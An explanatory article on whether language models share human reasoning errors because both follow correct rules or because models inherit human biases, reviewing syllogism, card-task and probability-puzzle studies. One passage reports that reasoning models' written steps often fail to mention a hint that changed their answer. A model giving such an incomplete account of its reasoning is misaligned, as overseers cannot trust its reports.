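# Whether AI Reasoning Resembles Human Reasoning Because Both Are Correct or Because Both Are Biased

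## The question and five possible explanations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text that often resembles human reasoning. They have also given the same wrong answers as people on many of the tests that psychologists devised to expose faults in human judgement. Researchers disagree about the cause of the resemblance. People and models may agree because both come close to following the rules of sound reasoning. But models also learned from text that people wrote, and may have picked up human faults along with human skills.

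Consider a reasoning problem with two premises. The first is that at least one of two descriptions is true: Jane is kneeling by the fire and watching television, or Mark is standing at the window and looking into the garden. The second is that Jane is kneeling by the fire. In March 2023, Koralus and Wang-Maścianica gave a problem of this kind to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and it concluded that Jane was watching television (*Humans in Humans Out*, 2023). Most people in several experiments make the same inference on problems of this form. It is a mistake, because if Mark is at the window looking into the garden and Jane is kneeling by the fire without watching television, both premises are true and the conclusion is false.

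The shared answer has several possible causes, and one matching answer is not enough to tell them apart. GPT-4 may have copied a mistake that is common in human writing. It may have learned a way of reasoning that usually works but fails on this problem, for both people and machines. Or the match may be an accident of the wording, and GPT-4 would make a mistake that no person makes on another version of the problem.

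### How a language model is made

Developers begin with pretraining. They take a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and tune those values until the network predicts well which piece of text comes next in an enormous collection, most of it written by people. GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, learned from hundreds of billions of words of websites, books and articles. Pretraining rewards good prediction whether or not the text is true, so if people usually write a false conclusion after certain premises, a perfect predictor writes it too.

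A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on example requests paired with good replies so that it answers more reliably. In preference training, human raters then compare the model's replies, and the training pushes it towards the sort they prefer. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and OpenAI pioneered it, according to Vitali and Banaji (2026) in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, replaced some of the human ratings with ratings by an AI system that applies a written list of principles. Either way, the model learns what its judges find acceptable, and a rater who falls for a fallacy may reward replies that contain it.

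Another kind of later training uses problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts, a program checks the results, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. The reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences about the responses, although people still choose the problems and decide which answers count as correct.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. The steps can run to thousands of words, but they are an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) cites experiments in which a hint in the question changed the models' answers, while their written steps mentioned the hint only a minority of the time. The pattern of a model's answers is therefore usually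 better evidence about its reasoning than its written steps are.

### What counts as an error

An answer is right or wrong by some rule, the normative standard. Psychologists and computer scientists mostly use three:

- Logical validity: a conclusion follows if it is true in every situation in which all the premises are true.
- The probability axioms: probabilities run from 0 to 1, a certainty has probability 1, and the probabilities of events that exclude each other add up.
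- Expected utility: the best option is the one with the highest average value, counting each outcome's value in proportion to its probability.

The situation with Mark at the window makes GPT-4's answer invalid. The probability axioms imply that two things together can never be more probable than either alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). The expected utility of an option is the sum of p × u over its possible outcomes, where p is an outcome's probability and u is its value to the person choosing.

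Expected utility theory lets people decide how much each outcome is worth to them. If someone can have either $40 for certain or an even chance of $100, the gamble averages $50, but they can refuse it without making a mistake if the first $40 matters far more to them than the next $60. Similarly, the axioms of probability require beliefs to be consistent with one another but put few limits on which beliefs a person starts with. An answer that looks like a mistake may therefore be a reasonable response to a question the experimenter did not mean to ask. Psychologists still dispute which standard is right for some famous tests.

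A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard, not a random slip. One way to detect a bias is to write two versions of a question that differ only in something irrelevant, such as a stray number, and see whether the answers shift. A model can fail such a test in a different way from people. Kraishan tested seven models for six well-known biases, and on four of the six the answers leaned in the opposite direction from the human bias. With five questions for each bias, however, only one of these reversals was statistically reliable.

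### Five explanations

The names below are labels of convenience and not established terms in the field.

The convergence explanation holds that models resemble people because both approach the same correct rules. It easily explains shared successes but has more trouble explaining shared failures. A defender can reply that these failures are temporary, or that a supposed failure was correct by a better standard. The second reply is sometimes right, but it needs an independent argument each time, because otherwise no result could count against convergence.

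The inheritance explanation holds that models copied human habits, including bad ones, from training text or from human raters. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), lists both routes among the causes of cognitive bias in models. The third cause it lists, the design of the networks, can produce bias without any copying. In the standard design, each position in a text can draw only on what came before it, which can make the order of information matter more than it should, whatever the training text contains.

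Koralus and Wang-Maścianica defend what can be called the one-process explanation. They hold that people treat the first premise about Jane and Mark as a question (is this the Jane situation or the Mark situation?) and the second premise as its answer. People then settle on the Jane situation and accept everything in it, including the part about television. The same steps give a correct result in other cases. Given "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace", a person picks the situation with the ace and validly concludes that there is a king. So a learner that masters ordinary good reasoning also acquires the fallacy, even from text in which correct reasoning heavily outnumbers mistakes. On this theory, people can avoid the error by raising further questions before settling on an answer (could Jane be by the fire in the Mark situation as well?), and a model that has learned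 to do that should stop making the error.

People and models also work under limits of data, memory and computation, and on the shared-constraints explanation, similar limits produce similar errors without any copying. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) offers a version of this explanation alongside inheritance. Most situations that people meet are believable, and so is most of the text that a model has to predict. Relying on what is believable therefore helps both, but it also leads both to make mistakes on logical problems with unbelievable conclusions. The limits may not match closely, though. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) points out that any set of data fits many possible patterns, so every learner needs built-in leanings towards some of them. Language models need far more data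 than people do, which suggests that their leanings are different.

Of the five explanations, surface resemblance implies the least similarity between AI and human reasoning. Classic tests appear all over the internet, along with the correct answers and the ones people typically give, so they also appear in training text. Researchers call this problem contamination. A model may reproduce what usually follows a familiar puzzle, and its errors on unfamiliar puzzles may look nothing like people's.

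*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a variant of the Monty Hall game. In the original game, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat, and switching then wins two times in three. In the variant, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host cannot tell from the other. The host chooses at random among the unchosen doors that hide sheep, and the sheep revealed is the unwanted one. If the contestant's door hides the wanted sheep, the host had to reveal the unwanted one. If it hides the car, the host had only a half chance of doing so. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the contestant's door hides the wanted sheep, so staying wins two times in three. Several models wrongly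 answered "switch".

That is the answer to the famous puzzle. People new to the original game tend to think that switching makes no difference, so a reflexive "switch" looks more like recall than a human error. More generally, Avena and colleagues found that the latest commercial models no longer made the classic errors on classic tests, but that accuracy fell by over 20% on average when the researchers disguised well-known paradoxes. Stronger models sometimes recognised the source anyway, so the figure is only a rough measure of how much familiarity helps. The fall in accuracy also does not show whether the new mistakes are ones people make.

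The five explanations lead to different expectations about four things that researchers can vary, at least in principle.

| Explanation | As models improve | After rewording | With different training data | Without human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Errors of all kinds shrink | Correct answers hold | Little change, given enough data | The same correct answers appear |
| Inheritance | Errors persist or become more human-like | Errors persist where the model learned a general habit | Errors follow the habits in the text and of the raters | Human-like errors disappear |
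| One process | Errors become more human-like, then shrink if the model learns to raise further questions | Errors persist | Removing fallacies from the text does not remove the errors | Errors appear only if the training teaches the same procedure |
| Shared constraints | Errors shrink as the limits loosen | Errors persist | Errors follow what is common in the data, whether or not the data contain fallacies | Errors appear under similar limits |
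| Surface resemblance | Errors vanish on familiar tests and continue on unfamiliar ones | The likeness breaks down | The likeness depends on whether the tests are in the data | The likeness disappears |

Inheritance and one process are the hardest pair to tell apart. Both can explain why errors grow more human-like as models improve, and both predict that the errors will survive rewording. A clean way to separate them is to remove the fallacies from the training text and train again. Lampinen and colleagues recommend experiments of this general sort, in which researchers change the training text or goal and see which biases appear. Outsiders cannot run them on commercial models, whose developers rarely publish the training data. The test in the last column is even harder to run, since a model trained without human text would have no human language in which to answer the questions. The closest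 alternatives are training on artificial data or with rewards for checkable answers.

The explanations can also combine. A model could inherit a weak tendency from its pretraining text, and raters who share the tendency could then strengthen it. Convergence may explain the resemblance in arithmetic but not in choices between gambles. The tests differ so much that it would be surprising if a single answer held for every kind of reasoning.

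### Sorting the wrong answers

Accuracy alone does little to distinguish the five explanations, because all of them are compatible with models that get better. They differ in which mistakes they predict will remain. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) judge whether each response is correct and whether it is human-like. For most purposes three categories are enough: correct answers, human-like errors (the wrong answer that people typically give to the same problem) and other errors. Hagendorff and colleagues use nearly the same categories, which they call correct, intuitive and atypical.

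Imagine three models that each answer 100 problems.

| | Correct | Human-like errors | Other errors | Human-like share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 15 | 35 | 30% |
| Model B | 80 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| Model C | 80 | 2 | 18 | 10% |

Model B makes far fewer errors than Model A, but a much larger share of them are human-like. The share rose because B makes almost no other errors. B makes one fewer human-like error than A, so the larger share doesn't show that its failings have become more human. Either the share or the count can mislead when read alone. Models B and C are equally accurate, but B's record fits inheritance or one process much better than C's, which looks more like surface resemblance.

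Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave seven models from 2023 twelve classic tasks, ten times each, because a model's answer to the same question can change between attempts. Claude 2 was wrong 34% of the time and Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, 77.5% of the time. According to their published proportions, about 37% of Claude 2's errors and 22% of the Llama model's were human-like, which is the pattern of B and A. But GPT-4, the most accurate of the seven, also had a human-like share of about 22%, based on only 23 wrong answers. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that the human-like share of errors rose with general capability across 38 models, while accuracy on the paper's problems did not.

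Some of a model's errors will match the typical human error by chance, and how many depends on the number of answers offered. If a problem has four answers and a model guesses among the three wrong ones, a third of its errors will match. If a problem has two answers, every error will match because there is only one wrong answer. A high share of human-like errors is therefore informative only when compared with the share expected by chance. Yes-or-no tests need other evidence, such as whether models get wrong the same problems that people find hard. Lampinen and colleagues made that comparison problem by problem.

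## Syllogisms judged by whether the conclusion is believable

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each of which relates two categories. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, the journal version of their 2022 preprint, give this pair of examples:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
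- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

People often accept the argument "all students are readers, some readers write essays, therefore some students write essays". They are much less likely to accept "all students are readers, some readers are professors, therefore some students are professors". Both have the form "all A are B, some B are C, therefore some A are C", which is invalid because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students.

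Validity depends on an argument's form, while truth depends on how the world is. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, illustrate the difference with two valid arguments of the same form. "All labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, therefore some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion. "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, therefore some dogs are cats" has a false one, but anyone who granted the premises would have to grant the conclusion too. (Both arguments rely on the traditional assumption that every category has at least one member.)

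In 1983 the psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard asked people to judge whether arguments were valid. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, participants called it valid about 90% of the time, according to the summary by Lampinen and colleagues. Participants also rejected some valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, but this effect was weaker. Psychologists call the pattern belief bias. It is one kind of content effect, in which accuracy changes with what a problem is about even though its logical form stays the same.

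### One test for people and models

To reduce the risk that models had seen the syllogisms in training, Lampinen and colleagues wrote new ones, in twelve sets of four. The four arguments in each set used the same three categories and covered every combination of valid or invalid with believable or unbelievable. In the set about reptiles, animals and flowers, the valid, believable argument was "all reptiles are animals, no flowers are animals, therefore no flowers are reptiles". Because the words hardly changed within a set, a model's reaction to particular words could not easily explain differences in its answers to the four arguments. Another version replaced the categories with invented words, so that the conclusions were neither believable nor unbelievable.

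In 2023 the researchers gave these questions to 625 people in the UK, each of whom judged a single syllogism. They also tested five language models. Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2, all from Google, had only been pretrained, while Google's Flan-PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had also been instruction-tuned. The researchers told both the people and the models to "assume that the first two sentences in the argument are true".

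Participants and models also did an easier task, a simple form of natural language inference. They completed sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are", choosing between "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". The correct completion, "bigger than seas", is false in the real world. People and models nearly always chose correctly, and their accuracy did not differ significantly between believable and unbelievable completions.

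On the syllogisms, believability made a large difference. Belief and logic agree when a valid argument has a believable conclusion or an invalid argument has an unbelievable one, and they conflict in the other two cases. The regression results that Lampinen and colleagues published imply these accuracies for three of the models:

| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict |
|---|---|---|
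| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

When belief and logic conflicted, PaLM 2-M, the medium-sized PaLM 2, scored far below the 50% expected from guessing. The human participants and the other two models showed significant effects in the same direction. As in earlier experiments with people, the main error was accepting any argument with a believable conclusion. When the conclusion was unbelievable, logic had more influence on the answers of people and the three strongest models. Chinchilla and PaLM 2-M did not show this difference.

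Each argument had only two possible answers, so comparing people and models problem by problem is more informative than comparing their error rates. Among arguments of the same type (invalid with a believable conclusion, for example), the models tended to do better on those that more people got right. When people's accuracy was ten percentage points higher on one argument than on another, the models' accuracy was about five points higher on average. The models were also slightly less confident on arguments that people took longer to judge. Recall of famous puzzles can't easily explain these links, because the arguments were new. On a harder logic test with cards, however, people and models made noticeably different errors.

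The method of scoring affected the accuracy figures. The researchers compared how much each question raised the probability of the answers "valid" and "invalid" above a baseline, rather than letting the models write freely. When they used the raw probabilities instead, several models answered "valid" for every argument. The models whose answers varied still favoured believable conclusions.

Models with only pretraining showed the bias, and instruction tuning made no consistent difference, so human raters cannot be its only source. Larger models were more accurate overall, but not necessarily less biased. This counts somewhat against the convergence explanation, although all five models are now old and the range of sizes was small.

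### Errors without anything to believe

Some syllogisms mislead people even when their conclusions are neither plausible nor implausible. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) used categories with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. They tested all 64 possible forms of premises, with 30 sets of words for each. They mainly tested four sizes of PaLM 2, again with only pretraining. The models had to reason step by step and choose from eight conclusions and "nothing follows". The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 139 people who had worked through all 64 forms in an earlier experiment.

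Of the 64 forms of syllogism, 27 have a valid conclusion. On these, the best PaLM 2 model was correct about 75% of the time and people about 50%. That comparison leaves out the other 37 forms, for which the correct answer is "nothing follows". People are reluctant to give that answer, and the models almost never gave it, so the models' accuracy on those forms was close to zero. This was partly due to the question format. When the researchers asked about each of the eight possible conclusions separately, the models rejected all eight much more often.

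Like people, the models were sensitive to the order of terms. The premises "some artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists" imply both "some artists are chemists" and the equivalent "some chemists are artists". People prefer the first conclusion, which matches the order of the premises, and tend to prefer the second when the premises present the terms in the opposite order. All four PaLM 2 models had the same preference, somewhat more strongly than people, and it did not clearly change with model size.

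Eisape and colleagues also looked for errors that people make with unusual consistency. On most hard syllogisms, people who err give different wrong answers. The researchers measured the spread of answers by its entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of responses that each answer receives. Entropy is zero if everyone gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out. When a form of syllogism has both low entropy and low accuracy, people agree on a wrong answer, which is a fallacy in the strict sense.

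One example starts with "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists". Most people wrongly conclude that no artists are chemists, but an artist can be a chemist without being a baker. The premises do imply that some chemists are not artists, namely the bakers, but people gave this answer only 3% of the time. The PaLM 2 models also did badly on this form, and their accuracy fell as they got larger. Across the 27 forms, the larger models were more accurate on average than the smaller ones, but their pattern of fallacies was closer to the human pattern.

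The inheritance and one-process explanations both predict this combination of fewer errors overall and more human-like errors among those that remain. In a preliminary test of Llama 2 models, however, the larger versions' fallacies resembled people's slightly less than the smaller versions' did. Simple copying also does not easily explain why PaLM 2 solved some forms that most people get wrong, such as "some B are A, no B are C". Eisape and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned better logic from the computer code in their training data, but they did not test this.

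The researchers tried to characterise the models' reasoning with mReasoner, a program based on a psychological theory of how people solve syllogisms. The program represents a few individuals who fit the premises (an artist who is a baker, say) and draws a conclusion from them. It then sometimes searches for a counterexample. The same procedure produces both correct answers and fallacies, depending on which individuals it represents and whether it searches, so it could be the procedure that the one-process explanation requires. Larger PaLM 2 models gave answers more like those from versions of the program that search more often, even when the researchers counted only errors. Llama 2's errors showed no such trend. The comparison assumes that models use human strategies, so it can't show that they do.

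### Validity and plausibility inside the model

Answers alone do not reveal how a believable conclusion pushes a model towards "valid". Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore examined the internal workings of ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion adjustable values. They used 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, and kept 30% for testing. They measured belief bias as follows:

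content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid, believable − accuracy on valid, unbelievable) + (accuracy on invalid, unbelievable − accuracy on invalid, believable)]

The content effect is 0 if believability makes no difference and 1 if it decides every answer. All ten models had a positive content effect, from 0.06 to 0.42, when they had to answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models of the same size, one from each Qwen generation.

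| | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-32B, immediate answer | Qwen3-32B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 61 | 93 | 90 | 87 |
| Invalid, believable | 68 | 87 | 86 | 98 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98 | 100 | 92 | 99 |
| Content effect | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The networks process text in layers. After each layer, a network holds a list of thousands of numbers for every position in the text, called activations. These can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction for "valid" in this space, the researchers recorded the activations at the last position before each answer. They averaged the activations from the cases that the model called valid, averaged those from the cases it called invalid, and subtracted:

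v(valid) = average before "valid" − average before "invalid"

The difference is an arrow from the typical "invalid" state to the typical "valid" one. The researchers sorted the cases by the model's answers, right or wrong, to find what the model treats as valid. They then asked the model whether single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", were true or false, and used the same subtraction to get an arrow for "plausible".

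An arrow like this might reflect something that doesn't influence the answer, so the researchers tested it by steering, which means changing the activations while the model is working. They added the "valid" arrow when the model was about to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was about to answer "valid". This reversed nearly every answer when done in the later layers, but almost none in the early layers. Steering with the "plausible" arrow had the same effect on judgements of truth.

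In the two models that the paper examines most closely, the "valid" and "plausible" arrows had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. As a control, the researchers compared the "valid" arrow with arrows from two other tasks, telling harmless requests from harmful ones and broader categories from narrower ones. These similarities were between −0.17 and 0.13, so not every pair of two-answer tasks produces similar arrows. The similarity between "valid" and "plausible" could still partly reflect a general approval of a sentence, which both "valid" and "true" express.

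Models with more similar arrows also had larger content effects. In a regression that controlled for prompt style, a 0.1 increase in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only ten models (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10). Using one arrow to steer the other judgement gives more direct evidence. Adding or subtracting the "plausible" arrow in at least some of the later layers reversed most judgements of validity, and the "valid" arrow did the same to judgements of truth. This worked less well only in the smallest Qwen-3 model, where about half of the answers changed.

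Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by changing the model's activations. They subtracted the average activations during the truth task from those during the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. Qwen2.5-32B's content effect fell from 0.35 to 0.07, but its accuracy barely changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. The intervention mostly spread the model's errors more evenly between believable and unbelievable arguments rather than reducing them.

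Step-by-step answers, in contrast, lowered the content effect on average and raised every model's accuracy. Surprisingly, they did not make the arrows for "valid" and "plausible" less similar. The researchers leave open why the content effect still fell, but their plots of the activations suggest an explanation. When models answered at once, many cases lay close to the border between "valid" and "invalid", where a small push from believability could change the answer. After written reasoning, the cases lay further from the border. The reasoning probably makes the logical answer clearer, so the same push changes fewer answers.

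None of this explains why the arrows are similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the similarity comes from the training text, because most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. A model trained on few valid arguments with false premises would be less likely to learn validity and truth as separate ideas. The researchers offer no evidence for this conjecture, and they examined only the last position before the answer, not how the judgement develops over the text.

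If this explanation is right, the bias would appear even if the writers of the training text were all perfect logicians, as long as they mostly argued from premises they believed. That would favour shared constraints over inheritance, because people also mostly meet arguments whose premises are believed. Training a model on text full of valid arguments with false premises would test the idea. The bias should shrink, even if the text also contained the usual human fallacies.

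### Whether relying on belief is a mistake

In daily life people rarely need to know whether an argument is valid. They want to know whether to believe its conclusion, and for that purpose what they already know matters. If an argument is valid, the probability axioms imply that its conclusion is at least as probable as its premises taken together:

P(conclusion) ≥ P(premise 1 and premise 2)

If an argument is valid, someone who gives its conclusion a probability of 1% must give the combined premises 1% or less. It is therefore sensible to remain unpersuaded by a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, though it is an error to say that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

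Some of the recorded errors may come from confusing these questions. Every valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise, and many people would not call such an argument "valid" in the everyday sense. Lampinen and colleagues told models to take the premises as true, and their stronger models erred mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave no such instruction, and seven of their ten models, when answering immediately, did worst on valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 29% of them. In one alternative prompt, they asked the models to judge "logical soundness", which in logic requires true premises. The two teams used different models and arguments, so the contrast is only suggestive.

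Chinchilla relied much more on what was believable in the easier task about seas and puddles when it was given no instructions. But removing the instructions changed little on the syllogisms, and five worked examples with correct answers reduced its bias only slightly. Misunderstanding the question therefore can't fully explain Chinchilla's bias on the syllogisms.

Alternatively, people and models may understand the question and often be able to find the valid conclusion, but let belief influence how readily they say "valid". When Lampinen and colleagues had Chinchilla pick the valid conclusion from a list, it did far better than chance and showed less bias. They note that people are similarly less biased when they choose between a valid and an invalid argument than when they judge one argument alone.

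Letting belief influence the answer can even be rational for someone who understands the question perfectly. Suppose that, in a person's experience, 80% of arguments with believable conclusions are valid but only 40% of those with unbelievable conclusions. Suppose also that the person's own check of the logic is right 70% of the time. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) If the conclusion is believable and the check comes out "invalid", the probability that the argument is valid is

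(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

so the best answer is still "valid". If the conclusion is unbelievable and the check comes out "valid", the probability is about 61%, and the best answer again is "valid", in line with the check. This person accepts every argument with a believable conclusion but follows the logic when the conclusion is unbelievable, which is roughly what people and the stronger models did in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues.

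Relying on believability was useless in the experiment, because the researchers made believable and unbelievable conclusions equally likely to be valid. But each participant saw only one syllogism and couldn't have discovered this. Their answers were wrong by the standard of logical validity, which is the right standard for the question they were asked. The strategy may still have been good for someone whose logic is unreliable.

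If the check is right 95% of the time, the 63% falls to 17%, and the person should follow the logic in every case, even though their view of how belief and validity go together has not changed. This would explain why step-by-step reasoning reduces the content effect while the arrows inside the model stay as similar as before. It also implies that belief bias should fade in models that reason more reliably.

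### Reasoning models and the 2026 competition

The Qwen-3 models offer a partial test because they are reasoning models. With reasoning, the models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had content effects below 0.02 on the main prompt. For the largest, Qwen3-32B, reasoning raised accuracy from 91% to 96% but left the content effect at 0.06, and the model still rejected 11 of 87 valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The researchers had asked the Qwen-3 models to keep their thinking short to save computing time, so longer reasoning might have done better.

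In 2026 SemEval, an annual event at which research teams tackle the same language problems, held a competition on belief bias in models. The competition, Task 11, required systems to separate logical form from content. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the basic version used 960 syllogisms, split equally among the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable. The score rewarded both high accuracy and a low content effect. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) describe other versions that covered 12 languages and added irrelevant premises. They entered a small network trained on syllogisms generated by rules, with a penalty for answers that followed plausibility.

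*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) found that Qwen 3 4B had a high content effect and limited skill with syllogisms when it worked alone. It was more useful when it only translated the arguments into formulas and left the judgement to a logic prover, a program that applies rules of inference without regard to what the terms mean. This result does not necessarily contradict the content effect below 0.02 that Bertolazzi and colleagues measured for a model of the same family and size, because that figure came from one step-by-step prompt, and the model's results varied widely when they reworded the prompt.

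Results from small models like these are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026, which reason far more reliably. The bias also becomes harder to measure as accuracy rises. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* warns that the competition's score could heavily penalise accurate, almost unbiased systems, because with few test items a handful of errors can look like a content effect.

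## The four-card task and the dispute over the correct answer

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the selection task in the 1960s. It is the harder logic test with cards, on which people and models made different errors. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant has to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether it is true that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

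The textbook answer is A and 7. Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, and only these two cards could have that combination. The K doesn't matter because the rule is about vowels. The 2 doesn't matter because the rule allows both vowels and consonants with even numbers.

Few people give this answer. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, cite figures from 1970 in which 46% of participants chose A and 2, 33% chose only A, 7% chose A, 2 and 7, and just 4% chose A and 7. The rule implies that an odd number has no vowel on its back, but not that an even number has one. Wason used examples and explanations to warn participants against inferring a vowel from an even number, but very few then got the answer completely right. Even academic mathematicians scored below 50% in a study that Lampinen and colleagues cite.

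People do much better when the rule is a familiar social one. Suppose each card represents a customer in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. The cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Many more participants correctly choose beer and 16, although the logical form is the same. Some psychologists think this is because people learn general patterns for handling permissions and duties, while others think people evolved an ability to spot cheats.

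In the bar version, the participant also takes the drinking-age rule as given and has to catch people who break it, so the textbook answer is clearly right. In the version with letters and numbers, the participant has to find out whether the rule is true, and psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about the correct answer.

### People and models on new rules

Lampinen and colleagues gave the card task to the same people and models they tested on the syllogisms. They wrote 12 realistic rules, such as "if the children are playing games then they must have finished their homework", and 12 arbitrary ones, such as "if the cards have a plural word then they must have a positive emotion". The cards for the plural-word rule showed "crises", "dog", "happiness" and "anxiety". Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right 17% of the time. When the first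 625 people did badly, the researchers recruited 360 more and offered them an extra 50 pence for a correct answer, but the bonus made no clear difference.

The published regressions imply these accuracies on a typical rule:

| | Arbitrary rule | Realistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| People who took up to 80 seconds | 8% | 12% |
| People who took longer | 16% | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 11% | 73% |
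| PaLM 2-L | 13% | 88% |

The models' accuracy varied greatly from rule to rule, so their overall averages were less extreme than these figures. Two of the larger models did better than chance even on the arbitrary rules. Realistic content helped the models far more than it helped people.

Their errors also differed. People most often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, like A and 2 in the original task. Surprisingly often, they also chose the two cards that concern the same half of the rule, like A and K. The models made both errors less often than people did, but they more often included a card like K, to which the rule does not apply. The models had tended to do better on the syllogisms that people found easier. The researchers found no significant link of this kind on the card task, although people's scores were so low that one would have been hard to detect.

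The models' poor results on arbitrary rules may partly come from the scoring. When the researchers scored answers by their probabilities without correcting for a baseline, PaLM 2-L scored over 75% in every condition, and some models' errors became more like people's. Every model that scored above chance still did better on realistic rules, so that finding is more dependable.

To find out what makes realistic rules easier, the researchers combined halves of different rules to make new ones, such as "if they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". The models scored well above chance on these, and the PaLM 2 models did better than on the sensible rules. On rules that contradict expectations, such as one requiring skydivers to have a wetsuit, the models were close to chance. People did poorly on both kinds of rule. Doctors have no duty to carry parachutes, so familiarity with a particular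 duty can't explain the models' success on that rule. The realistic cards were also no easier to classify. Chinchilla matched "crises" with "plural word" about as well as it matched "surgeon" with "doctor".

*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on 160 new problems. Half of the rules expressed duties, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and half were arbitrary descriptions of cards. The models could choose any number of cards, and an answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right two. The table gives results for five of the models, prompted without worked examples or instructions to reason step by step. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and the Qwen3 model are reasoning models.

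| Model | Duties | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 60% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |

All nine models did better on duties with every style of prompt, by between 5 and 45 percentage points.

People may choose A and 2 because they are looking for cases that confirm the rule, or simply because those are the cards it mentions. Some of the rules contained a "not", which helps to separate these explanations. If the rule is "if there is a vowel on one side, there is not an even number on the other", the 2 could break the rule, and someone looking for confirmation should choose the 7 instead. People still tend to choose A and 2, which is the correct answer for this rule. Psychologists use the term "matching bias" for this tendency to choose the cards that a rule mentions.

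Abe and colleagues found broadly the same tendency in the models. When a rule stated a duty without a "not", gpt-oss-20b chose the second card it needed, the equivalent of the 7, 55% of the time. When the second half of such a rule contained a "not", so that the rule mentioned this card, the model chose it 95% of the time.

The strongest models made different mistakes from people on descriptive rules. Qwen3-32B chose the equivalent of the 7 in 90% of these problems, compared with about 11% of people in the 1970 figures. Most of its mistakes came from also turning over an unnecessary card. All four reasoning models chose unnecessary cards more often when the rule did not mention them, which is the opposite of matching bias. Like people, the better models did better on rules about duties, but they mostly avoided the typical human error. This does not fit well with the inheritance or one-process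 explanations.

Grander, Mosub and Kordova's *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) found that three commercial chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also did consistently better than people on a modified version of the task. The models may have recognised the task, because Wason's puzzle and its solution have been in textbooks for decades, or they may have reached the textbook answer by good reasoning, as the convergence explanation predicts. The second would be convergence on correct rules only if the textbook answer is correct.

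### Choosing cards to gain information

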